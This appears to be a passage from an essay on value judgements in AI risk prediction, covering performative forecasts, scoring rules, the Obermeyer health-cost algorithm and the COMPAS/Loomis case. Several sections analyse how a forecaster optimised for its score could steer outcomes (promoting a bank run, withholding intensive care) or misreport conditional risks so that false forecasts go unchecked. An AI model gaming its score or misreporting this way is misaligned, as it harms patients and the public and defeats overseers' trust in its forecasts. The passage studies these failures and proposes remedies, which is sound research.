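| One of several equally accurate models | Averaging them may predict better | Who gains and who loses if the developer picks one |

Only the first choice is purely epistemic. The others can have both epistemic and ethical reasons, and in practice the reason is often convenience.

For any given patient, both models give the same number. Strictly speaking, though, the independence claim would be true only of the first developer's model, because ethical values influenced the second. The doctor ordering scans has little reason to care which of the two she gets, and far more reason to care how the model performs near a threshold of 1%.

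A developer can tell her that with decision curve analysis, a method from medical statistics that plots how much benefit a model gives at each threshold. Flores and colleagues connect this method with scoring rules. If the developer publishes the whole curve for models A and B, the doctor can see that she should use B, and the surgeon can see that he should use A. This applies Jeffrey's advice to testing models, since the developer reports the results and each user decides which errors matter. The advice is harder to apply to training, because a developer who can afford to build only one model must choose a loss function before the doctor or the surgeon sees any results.

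## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Proper scoring rules reward honesty as long as the forecast doesn't affect the event, but many forecasts do. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues use this example in *Performative Prediction* (2020) and call such predictions performative.

When publishing a forecast changes the event, the event's probability depends on which number the forecaster publishes, so there is no single probability for her to find. If r(q) is the probability of the event after she publishes q, then a forecast q is self-consistent when r(q) = q, meaning that it is correct once published. Perdomo and colleagues define a similar condition for whole models, called performative stability. A stable model is the best one for the data that its own use produces, so retraining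 it on those data would not change it.

### An intensive-care forecast that cannot be right

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted mortality is above 70%. Patients in one group have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it.

| Published forecast | Extra care | Actual risk of death |
|---|---|---|
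| 70% or less | No | 90% |
| More than 70% | Yes | 20% |

No forecast for this group matches the death rate that results from issuing it. If the hospital kept retraining the system, the system might forecast 90% and 20% of the patients would die, then it might forecast 20% and 90% would die, and so on.

A forecast of exactly 70% gets the best score, with an expected Brier penalty of (0.7 − 0.9)² + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.13. Any higher forecast triggers the extra care and has an expected penalty of more than (0.7 − 0.2)² + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.41. So a system optimized only for its score would output the highest number that leaves these patients without extra care, and 90% of them would die.

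The sudden change at 70% rules out a correct forecast. If the probability of the event changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one self-consistent forecast exists. Suppose the unit gave extra care to nobody at a forecast of 60%, to everybody at 80%, and to a steadily rising share in between. A forecast of about 67% would then be correct, because a third of the patients would get extra care and the average risk would be 0.9 − 0.7/3. But about 67% of the patients would still die, compared with 20% if all of them got extra care.

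### Two correct forecasts of a bank run

A question can also have several correct answers. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run becomes:

r(q) = q − 1.5 × (q − 0.1) × (q − 0.6) × (q − 0.9)

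The part after the first q is zero when q is 10%, 60% or 90%, so all three forecasts are self-consistent. Publishing 30% would make a run 24.6% likely, and publishing 75% would make it 77.2% likely. If the newspaper kept changing its forecast to match the resulting probability, the forecast would move towards 10% from any starting point below 60%, and towards 90% from any starting point above 60%.

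A forecaster cannot use accuracy to choose between 10% and 90%. The expected Brier penalty of a self-consistent forecast is q(1 − q), which is 0.09 for both, and log loss also gives them equal penalties. If newspapers published 10% for a hundred such banks, about 10 would suffer runs, compared with about 90 if they published 90%. Both sets of forecasts would be calibrated. Learning more about the bank would not help the forecaster choose, because the forecaster already knows how depositors would respond to each number.

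The forecaster therefore needs some other reason to choose. "Bank runs are bad" is a good reason, but it is a value judgement. A coin toss favours neither outcome, but it carries an even chance of a needless crisis. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, worries that a capable system could exploit any freedom to choose among self-consistent answers, and notes that Scientist AI currently leaves this step to audited human judgement.

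### What the score rewards

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases in which the only self-consistent forecast does not get the best score. They also show that, under fairly mild conditions, this is typical when forecasts affect outcomes.

A forecast that matches the probability it brings about can have a worse expected score than one that doesn't. An example from Perdomo and colleagues shows this, with a story and numbers added. Suppose a newspaper forecasts whether a shop will close this year, and gloomy forecasts scare customers away. If the newspaper publishes q as the probability of closure, the actual probability is 0.56 + 0.2q. The only forecast that matches the resulting probability is 70%, which has an expected Brier penalty of 0.210. Publishing 77% makes closure 71.4% likely and has a lower expected penalty of 0.207.

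The expected Brier penalty is still (q − p)² + p(1 − p), but the probability p now depends on the forecast q. The first term measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second measures how hard the event is to predict, which the forecaster normally can't change. Here she can reduce the second term by choosing a forecast that pushes p away from one half, and the reduction is larger than the penalty added by forecasting almost six points too high. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call the two ways of improving a score learning and steering.

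Steering makes the bank example worse. On the curve above, publishing 100% makes a run 94.6% likely and gives the best possible Brier score, a penalty of 0.054 compared with 0.09 for either honest forecast. Under log loss, the best forecast to publish is about 97%. A system that fully optimised either score would therefore promote the run even though nobody had given it any preference about banks, and the disinterest claim would be false of it.

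For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that keep the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as the designer wants, provided there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the event. But these rules penalise the same error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, which makes them hard to use. They also favour either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast, so whoever picks the rule may in effect decide whether the bank suffers a run. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honest in this way.

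*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) suggests scoring only the gap between the forecast q and the probability p that it produces. Developers cannot observe p, but they can estimate the squared gap from repeated cases. If two independent cases receive the same forecast q and have outcomes y₁ and y₂, then (q − y₁)(q − y₂) equals (q − p)² on average. Scoring only the gap removes the reward for steering, but all three self-consistent forecasts of the bank run get a perfect score of zero, so the score still does not determine which one to report.

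Training can also avoid steering by treating the latest data as fixed at each step, so that the system gets no credit for changing them. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and small changes to the model have only small effects on the data. The intensive-care unit violates the second condition, because moving a forecast from 70% to 71% changes a patient's treatment. In the bank example, retraining does settle, but an accident of training would decide the outcome, because a starting forecast of 55% leads to 10% and one of 65% leads to 90%.

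Most forecasting systems learn from historical data, which their forecasts cannot change. Hudson lists ways steering could still arise. For example, a system might search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score, or competition might favour systems whose forecasts come true most often. The mathematics does not show how likely these possibilities are.

### Accurate models that harm patients

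A forecast can do harm even when the system does not steer the outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for the patients a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds it from the patients it helps most.

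Suppose the two groups are equally large, and their chances of surviving six months are:

| | With radiotherapy | Without radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 70% | 65% |
| Fast-growing tumour | 50% | 30% |

Before the change, the model correctly predicts survival of 70% in the first group and 50% in the second. If the centre treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 60%, survival in the second group falls to 30%. Such models are often judged by their AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the groups' outcomes are now further apart. Anyone monitoring only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved, even though 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours were dying within six months.

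van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen under simple conditions. Doctors previously treated everybody or nobody, the model divides patients into two groups and changes the treatment of one, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment helps both groups and doctors reserve it for those with the better outlook, the AUC cannot fall. Whether that is good news depends on the old policy. If nobody had received radiotherapy before, the same pattern would mean that the slow-growing group had gained. The evidence consists of proofs and simulations rather than hospital records, though harmful cases appeared in the simulations without extreme treatment effects.

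Checking calibration would reveal a change here, since the model gives the second group a 50% chance of survival and only 30% survive. But a helpful model can lose its calibration too. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs, which keep the blood pressure from falling, so the model appears to exaggerate the risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for treatment decisions, because it has either changed nobody's treatment or changed only treatments that made no difference.

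Retraining the radiotherapy model would restore its calibration. It would give the second group 30%, the centre would continue to withhold treatment, and 30% would survive. Because the forecast would match an outcome it had helped cause, neither the AUC nor calibration would then reveal the problem. Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. In their example, a hospital denies the machine to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. The model gives 9% to a patient with lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital denies it to that patient. Such patients die without it, and the retrained model gives the next ones 0%. Because the hospital no longer treats these patients, it would not find out if the technology had improved.

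*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, though this leaves less data to learn from. A more direct check is to randomise which doctors have access to the model and compare how their patients fare. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best test, and it measures patient outcomes rather than the model's predictive accuracy.

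### A separate forecast for each action

The intensive-care problem disappears if the system gives two risks, 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Both remain correct whatever the hospital does. Boeken and colleagues show that this works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action it is conditional on. Climate scientists do something similar when they project temperatures for different levels of emissions.

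Conditional forecasts are harder to use for the bank run. A newspaper could publish one probability of a run if the central bank guarantees deposits and another if it does not, but either number might still frighten depositors directly. The actions on which forecasts are conditioned must also be specific enough. In Hudson's example, a forecast for each restaurant could still influence what a diner orders there.

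Medical researchers call such forecasts "prediction under intervention". They would have prevented the radiotherapy mistake by showing that treatment adds 20 percentage points for fast-growing tumours and only 5 for slow-growing ones. But if every past patient received radiotherapy, the records contain no evidence about survival without it. Balcarcel and colleagues say that models for making these forecasts ideally use data from randomised trials, and without such data need strong assumptions about why some patients got a treatment and others did not.

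Separate forecasts also create a new incentive to misreport. Suppose a patient's risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. The expected Brier penalty of an honest forecast is 0.09 without the care and 0.16 with it, so the predictor scores better if the hospital withholds the care. It can cause this by forecasting that the care would raise the risk to 95%. The hospital then never gives the care, and nobody discovers that the forecast was false. Hudson cites a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that, with a single predictor, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike lets a decision-maker always choose the option she prefers.

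Hudson's solution is to use two or more predictors and score each on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals. If two predictors both falsely report a 95% risk, they are equally accurate and each scores zero. If one switches to the true figure of 20%, and the hospital acts on the more favourable forecast, the patients get the care. The accurate predictor's expected penalty is then 0.16 and its rival's is 0.72, so the accurate predictor's expected score is 0.56. Neither predictor gains from making the outcome easier to predict, because that would help both equally.

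Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no predictor can do better by changing its own forecasts, the decision-maker takes the action she would prefer if she knew the truth. This is close to what Jeffrey wanted, since the hospital ranks the outcomes and the score does not need to include that ranking. But the proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, and the basic version does not guarantee honest forecasts for actions nobody takes. In a small simulation with eight possible actions, competing predictors became more accurate and their users did better. With ordinary training that rewarded steering, forecasts across all the actions became less accurate and users' gains levelled off earlier.

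### Forecasting as if unread, giving a range, or staying silent

Another proposal is to ask how likely the event would be if nobody read the answer. For the intensive-care patients, that probability is 90%. A doctor who understands it as the risk without extra care can use it, but a family who reads it after the care has started will be far too pessimistic. Heitzig objects that the answer describes a world in which nobody reads it, when the person asking does. Checking such forecasts also requires cases in which nobody acted on them, and in intensive care that would mean leaving some patients without extra care.

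Heitzig proposes reporting a range set by a fixed rule, which leaves the system nothing to choose. For simple questions, and under a mild assumption about how people react, one end of the range is the probability if the system gives no answer, and the other is the self-consistent forecast that repeated correction would reach. If the chance of a run were 30% without a forecast, the newspaper would publish "10% to 30%". Its readers would not learn that a forecast of 90% could also have proved correct. A variant that includes every self-consistent forecast would give "10% to 90%", which is of little use to a depositor. Designers must still choose between the two versions, but they can choose once instead of for each bank.

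Publishing nothing avoids misleading anyone, but it leaves the intensive-care patients with a 90% risk of death. In the bank example, it leaves the chance of a run at 30%, when publishing an accurate forecast of 10% would have lowered it. Silence can also influence people. If a newspaper that usually rates every bank omits one, depositors may suspect that it is in trouble. Deciding when to publish nothing means comparing these harms, which is again a value judgement.

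### Questions that the answer cannot affect

Publishing the probability of rain in Montreal does not change the weather, so this problem does not arise. Balcarcel and colleagues contrast rain with the price of oil, where forecasting a rise can make traders buy and push the price up. Short-term forecasts can also avoid the problem. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid-19 forecasters who looked only a short way ahead, so that changes in public health policy would have little time to affect the numbers.

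Part of the difficulty disappears when a forecast has only a weak effect on what it forecasts. If any change in the forecast changes the probability by less than that amount, as with the shop, there is exactly one self-consistent forecast, so nobody has to choose between several. There is still a reward for exaggerating, but it is small when the effect is small.

Jeffrey's vaccine laboratory also avoids this problem, because a lot is either contaminated or clean before the laboratory reports on it. If the laboratory instead forecast whether a child would catch polio from the lot, a high probability would lead the physician to discard the lot, which would make the forecast wrong. By reporting on the vaccine, the laboratory can give her a probability that stays correct whatever she decides.

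## Risk scores in use and the choice of question

In Jeffrey's example, the physician, the veterinarian and the manufacturer agree that the laboratory has to find out whether a lot contains active polio virus, and they all mean the same thing by it. Hospitals and courts often start with vaguer questions, such as which patients need extra help or which defendants are dangerous. Many of them buy risk scores, which software calculates from a person's records to estimate how likely some outcome is. A doctor or a judge then decides what to do. Risk scores provide one of the longest records of Jeffrey's division of labour in practice, and much of the trouble with them begins with the choice of what to predict.

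Rudner set aside the choice of problem as pre-scientific, because he wanted to show that scientists make value judgements within science itself. But if a patient misses out on care because the software was built to predict the wrong thing, the harm is just as great even though the mistake came before the science.

### Values inside the question

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls a claim "mixed" if it states a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its terms depends on a value judgement. One example is the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Testing it requires surveys and measurements of stress, but also a view of what it is for someone's life to go well. Some psychologists measure well-being by the balance of pleasant over unpleasant feelings, others by people's satisfaction with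 their lives, and others by strengths such as competence and a sense of meaning.

The definition limits what a study can find. A psychologist who measures only pleasant feelings cannot find that a tormented artist's life is going well, however many artists she interviews.

Probabilities have the same problem. The meaning of "this child has a 30% chance of coming to harm" depends on whether harm includes an occasional smack or a missed year of school. Someone also has to decide what medical care is supposed to achieve, and whether a man who smokes cannabis on parole has reoffended, even though "need" and "reoffending" sound more factual than "harm". Alexandrova points out that mixed claims would still contain values even if ethics had no influence on how much evidence scientists demand. Jeffrey's proposal therefore does not help here, because stating the probability of harm still requires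 deciding what counts as harm.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel had a reply in 1961, when he distinguished appraising something (judging it by an ideal one endorses) from estimating how far it has the features the ideal describes. A doctor can estimate how far a patient's blood falls short of the standard for anaemia without judging whether the standard is a good one. On this view, scientists should turn mixed claims into conditional ones, such as "If needing care means having three or more active chronic illnesses next year, this patient has a 40% chance of needing care." People who disagree about what counts as need can all accept that statement. Dressel made the same kind of reply about climate "impacts".

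Alexandrova objects that somebody still has to choose the definition of well-being. Scientists could adopt the one their community uses, but people within a community disagree, and any rule for settling the disagreement is itself a value judgement. They could report results for every definition, but there are too many, including one that equates well-being with knowledge of God. They could leave the choice to philosophers or elected officials, but Alexandrova thinks this would waste what scientists have learned. For example, developmental psychologists came to regard attachment as crucial to a child's well-being because they knew what had happened to orphans in institutions.

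The objection about numbers is weaker against a machine than against a research team, because software that can give a probability for any well-defined statement can do so for twenty definitions of need with little extra work, provided the data exist. The objection about wasted knowledge is stronger against a machine. A psychologist who has worked with orphans for years may realise that her study is measuring the wrong thing, but an administrator who puts the wrong question to a probability-only AI gets an accurate answer and no warning that the question is wrong.

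Alexandrova describes two dangers: imposition, where researchers use a definition that the people they study have good reason to reject, and inattention, where researchers fail to notice that they have made a value judgement. For example, a British Treasury economist once told a civil servant Alexandrova knew, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" Nagel's conditional statements are a good remedy for inattention, but they do not prevent imposition. To prevent it, Alexandrova argues in *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, researchers have to make these judgements openly and include the people concerned.

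The remedy for inattention also works only while the people using the number know the definition behind it. If a hospital's software predicts one thing and its doctors think it predicts another, the doctors are missing the condition ("if the outcome is defined this way") that made the answer neutral.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, documented a case of this kind. American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, the system automatically identified patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment and prompted doctors to consider enrolling anyone above the 55th.

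Outside researchers rarely see how such software works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, the input data and the target variable, along with medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, higher blood pressure and worse kidney function.

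The software did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year, and it did this well for both groups. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicted cost accurately was bound to rank Black patients below equally ill white patients.

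More accurate cost predictions would not have helped. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) explain why in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, which discusses how researchers test machine learning models. A good score on unseen data supports the conclusion that the model will predict the same outcome well in similar cases. Conclusions about a broader concept need further assumptions, which need their own evidence. The hospital needed to assume that cost tracks illness equally well for all patients, and no test of cost predictions could have checked that.

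To see how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. They looked at the patients each model placed in roughly the top 3%.

| Model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
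| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target and reasonably well on the others, so a developer could have defended any of them as a way of finding patients to help. But the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. It then worked with the researchers to try a prediction target that combined health with cost. With the new target, the excess of chronic illnesses among Black patients over white patients with the same scores fell, by one measure, from 48,772 to 7,758, or 84%. The researchers also ran a simulation that swapped healthier white patients for sicker Black patients until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%, but no retrained model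 achieved that increase.

The software was disinterested, as claimed, in that it had no stake in who received care. Choosing to predict cost was not obviously malicious or even careless, since one aim of the programmes was to save money and insurers keep good records of costs. Reporting only a probability would have changed nothing, because "This patient has a 90% chance of being among the most expensive 3%" could be perfectly calibrated and still put the same people at the front of the queue.

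Using the word "expensive" might still have helped, because a doctor who knows that the score predicts cost has a reason to look again at a sick patient with a low score. The doctors at this hospital corrected very little. The patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if they had picked at random among patients with similar scores. If they had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level, the figure would have been 26.9%.

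Replacing cost with illness still leaves a second substitution, because the hospital wants to know whom the programme will help most and assumes it is the sickest patients. An extra appointment may not help some very sick patients, but it might help a patient with early diabetes a great deal. To identify who would benefit most, the hospital would need two forecasts for each patient, one with the programme and one without it, as in the intensive-care example.

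It is hard to say how common such cases are. Cost was a common target, and the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type by how accurately they predicted it. But the size of the gap in illness is known for only one product, and Obermeyer and colleagues infer but do not show that similar mechanisms operate in lending, hiring and policing. Researchers can study only the systems they have access to, and nobody knows whether those are typical.

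### Arrests as a stand-in for crimes

Courts face the same difficulty with less information. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues that machine learning systems contain values for much the same reason human decisions do, because their designers have to make trade-offs. His main example is software that predicts recidivism, or a return to crime, and he examines the Wisconsin Supreme Court's influential ruling on its use, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

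Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also believed that he had been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. He scored high on all three of its scales: risk before trial, risk of any new crime and risk of violent crime. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk scores. Loomis received two consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison and five under supervision.

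COMPAS calculates its scores from a defendant's criminal file and an interview. Wisconsin's corrections department warned that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of breaking the terms of supervision would score medium or high for violence even if they had never committed a violent offence. But the scale is called "violent recidivism risk", which suggests that the person has been violent before.

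Researchers usually test the accuracy of such scores by counting new arrests, because arrests are what the records contain. Suppose that 100 people return from prison to each of two neighbourhoods, and 40 in each commit a new crime within two years. Police arrest 30 of the 40 in the first neighbourhood, which they patrol heavily, and 20 in the second. If nobody is wrongly arrested, a calibrated prediction of arrest will average 30% in the first and 20% in the second. A judge who takes these figures for the risk of crime will think that people from the first neighbourhood are 50% more dangerous, although both groups reoffend at the same rate.

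The arrest records alone would not reveal the mistake. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare costs with blood tests, but courts have no comparable measure of undetected crime, and surveys that ask people about their own offences are a rough substitute. The distortion is probably smaller for murder, which police investigate everywhere, than for drug possession. A court that wants to limit it can ask about arrests for serious violence instead of all arrests, but this leaves fewer cases to learn from and is also a choice about which crimes matter most.

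### Why calibrated scores give unequal error rates

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants with no new arrest in the following two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did have a new arrest, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

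Northpointe disputed the analysis and argued that its scores meant the same thing for both groups. The same data give this some support. Among defendants rated medium or high, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again.

Both sides could be right because the two groups had different base rates, or shares of people with a new arrest (51% and 39%). In a small example of how this happens, two groups of 100 people receive scores of either 60% or 20%, and the scores are calibrated in both groups.

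| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 60% | 50, of whom 30 have a new arrest | 25, of whom 15 have a new arrest |
| People with a score of 20% | 50, of whom 10 have a new arrest | 75, of whom 15 have a new arrest |
| Base rate | 40% | 30% |
| False alarms: the 60% score among people with no new arrest | 20 of 60, or 33% | 10 of 70, or 14% |
| Misses: the 20% score among people with a new arrest | 10 of 40, or 25% | 15 of 30, or 50% |

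A score of 60% means the same in each group, and 40% of the people who have it will have no new arrest. These people are false alarms, and group A has more of them because more of its people have that score. Group A also has fewer people with no new arrest overall, so a larger share of them are false alarms.

The conflict does not depend on having only two scores, or on drawing a line between them. In any group, calibrated scores average out to the base rate, p. Let x be the average score of people who have a new arrest and y the average score of people who don't. Then:

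p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

Rearranging gives y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p). If two groups have the same x and the same y, they must therefore also have the same base rate. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 1 and y is 0, so the left-hand side is undefined. In the example, people with no new arrest have an average score of 33% in group A and 26% in group B. Among people with no new arrest, a system that reported only calibrated probabilities would therefore still give higher average scores to those in the group with more arrests.

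Two groups can sometimes have the same error rates at a particular cut-off. Suppose that in one group, half the people have a score of 80% and half have 20%. In a second group, 32 people in every 100 have a score of 50% and the rest have about 6%. With a cut-off of 40%, 20% of the people in each group who are not rearrested are flagged, and 20% of those who are rearrested are missed. But a person above the cut-off has an 80% chance of a new arrest in the first group and a 50% chance in the second, so a judge who sees only which side of the cut-off someone falls on cannot tell these risks apart.

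In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), which uses the Broward County data, Alexandra Chouldechova points out that a score can be free of predictive bias and still harm one group more than another, depending on how and where people use it. Using a calibrated score to allocate places on a job-training scheme gives group A more help, while using the same probabilities to decide who stays in jail causes more needless detention in group A.

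Skeem and Lowenkamp observe in *Using Algorithms to Address Trade-Offs Inherent in Predicting Recidivism* that human predictions involve the same trade-off, so doing without software would not remove it. A judge who equalised error rates by intuition would have to be badly calibrated for at least one group, or mean something different by "dangerous" in each.

Calibration suits Jeffrey's purposes better than equal error rates do, because a user can compare a score with her threshold only if the score means the same thing for everyone. She can still decide that the difference in false alarms is intolerable and set different thresholds for different groups, though she will then be treating people with the same probability differently. That choice is mathematically unavoidable, but the predictor does not have to make it for her. Both measures are also calculated as if arrest records showed who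 had committed crimes, so in the two neighbourhoods above, equal error rates would be no better a guide to crime than calibrated scores.

### From a probability to "high risk"

COMPAS gives judges a score from 1 to 10 instead of a probability. The score shows how a defendant ranks in a comparison group. Under Northpointe's guidance, scores of 1 to 4 are low, 5 to 7 are medium and 8 to 10 are high. ProPublica's error rates depend on these bands because it counted both medium and high scores as predictions of a new arrest. If it had counted only high scores, it would have found fewer false alarms and more misses among both Black and white defendants.

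A person's rank depends on who else is being compared. The parties in the Loomis case disagreed about how COMPAS used gender, because Northpointe kept its method secret. The State said the program assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same gender. Suppose a man and a woman each have a 40% chance of a new arrest. If this is higher than the risk of 85% of women but only 55% of men, she ranks in the ninth decile of women and he ranks in the sixth decile of men. The judge would see "high" for her and "medium" for him.

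The label "high" also hides a decision about what the risk is high enough to justify. If the "high" band began at a 40% chance of a new arrest, a judge who jailed everyone in it would be acting as though wrongly releasing someone were at least 1.5 times as bad as wrongly jailing someone, since 0.6/0.4 is 1.5. Another judge who thought jailing a harmless person was the worse mistake would want a threshold above 50%. She could apply it only if she saw the probabilities, because the label "high" covers both a 41% risk and a 90% one.

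So Jeffrey's remedy works better for the bands than for any other part of COMPAS. Northpointe could have reported a calibrated probability with a range around it instead of the ranks and labels.

The health software's cut-offs were also ranks, but their purpose was to fix the number of places. A hospital that takes only the top 3% has the same number of places however high the patients' risks are. In a year when everyone is sicker, some people who would have qualified before will miss out. The hospital could not learn from a probability how many nurses to pay for.

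### What the court required

Loomis argued that using the scores had violated his right to due process, partly because Northpointe's secrecy prevented him from checking their accuracy. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. He had been able to check the answers that went into the scores, such as his 12 previous arrests, and the sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

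But the court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. Judges may use the scores as one factor, but not the deciding one, in determining whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision. These decisions are difficult to separate, because for a defendant who will get either prison or probation, deciding that he cannot live safely in the community comes close to deciding that he should go to prison.

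The court also required sentencing reports that include COMPAS scores to list these limits and carry written cautions. Judges must learn that:

- Northpointe has kept secret how the program weighs its factors.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.
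- The comparison group is national, and nobody had yet checked the scores on Wisconsin's population.
- Northpointe designed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The warnings are useful, and the court said that they should change as new research appeared. But none of them covers the target variable or the cut-offs, so a judge can read all five without learning whether "recidivism" means a new arrest or a new conviction, over what period, or what probability corresponds to an 8. If the report replaced "8, high" with "40% chance of a new arrest for any offence within two years, compared with 35% for all defendants here", it would still be short, and the judge would know what the program had predicted.

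Loomis also objected to the use of gender. The State replied that men and women reoffend at different rates, so a score that left gender out would be wrong about both, and the court agreed that including it made the scores more accurate. Accuracy is a question about the evidence, but whether a court may treat a man more harshly because other men reoffend more often is an ethical and legal question. Loomis cited a 1976 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21, although Oklahoma had statistics to support the difference. That ruling was based on equal protection, and Loomis had not made an equal protection claim, so the Wisconsin court did not have to decide the point.

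### Who made which choice

In both cases the developers made some of the important choices and the users made others. Reporting only a probability would have removed fewer of these choices than Jeffrey might have hoped.

| Choice | Who made it | Would reporting only a probability have removed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting cost instead of illness | The manufacturer | No, because it would have been a probability of high cost |
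| Counting new arrests as new crimes | Northpointe and the researchers who tested its scores | No |
| Using gender | Northpointe | Only its use in ranking people |
| Dividing scores into low, medium and high | Northpointe | Yes |
| Taking the top 3% of patients | The health system | No, but this already belonged to the user |
| Using a score designed for supervision in sentencing | The courts | No |

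The independence claim is hard to settle for either system, since developers may have chosen costs and arrests only because the records were easy to get. The division-of-labour claim is easier to judge. A doctor who thinks she is choosing the sickest patients but is choosing the most expensive ones has not made the decision Jeffrey meant to leave to her. The manufacturer has made part of it, probably without noticing, which is a clear case of what Alexandrova calls inattention.

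Telling the doctor what the target is would give her back part of that decision, but she still couldn't change the target. A general system that answers any question would have an advantage over a product with one built-in target, because the doctor could ask about hospital stays, then about uncontrolled diabetes, and see which patients moved up the list. The quality of the answers would still depend on the same incomplete records.

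Choosing the question is harder for a court, because sentencing has several aims. The Wisconsin court listed deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and keeping dangerous people away from others. The chance of a new arrest bears mainly on the last aim, and has nothing to do with how much punishment someone deserves. The court therefore called a risk score "a poor fit" for deciding the length of a sentence. A judge who sees a number for only one aim may give it more weight than she intended. Experiments can test whether judges respond this way.

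*Interventions over Predictions* (2017) goes further, arguing that the main ethical dispute about these tools concerns their purpose rather than their bias or accuracy. Even if the judge had known that Loomis had exactly a 60% chance of a new arrest, she would not have known what might lower it. She would have needed a separate probability for each possible sentence, such as prison, probation with drug treatment, or probation with help finding work. Courts could ask for those numbers, but they are hard to estimate from past cases because judges, like doctors choosing treatments, did not choose sentences at random.

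## Experiments on people who are given probabilities

Jeffrey's physician takes the laboratory's 1%, combines it with her own view of how bad an infection would be, and decides. This works only if people do combine such numbers with their own values and seeing the number does not change those values.

The second condition is hard to test. If a judge jails more people after seeing risk scores, she may have learned that the defendants are more dangerous than she thought, which is what the scores are for. The worry is that she will also give danger more weight relative to liberty, because danger is the only consideration given a number.

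### Loans, bail and the weight of risk

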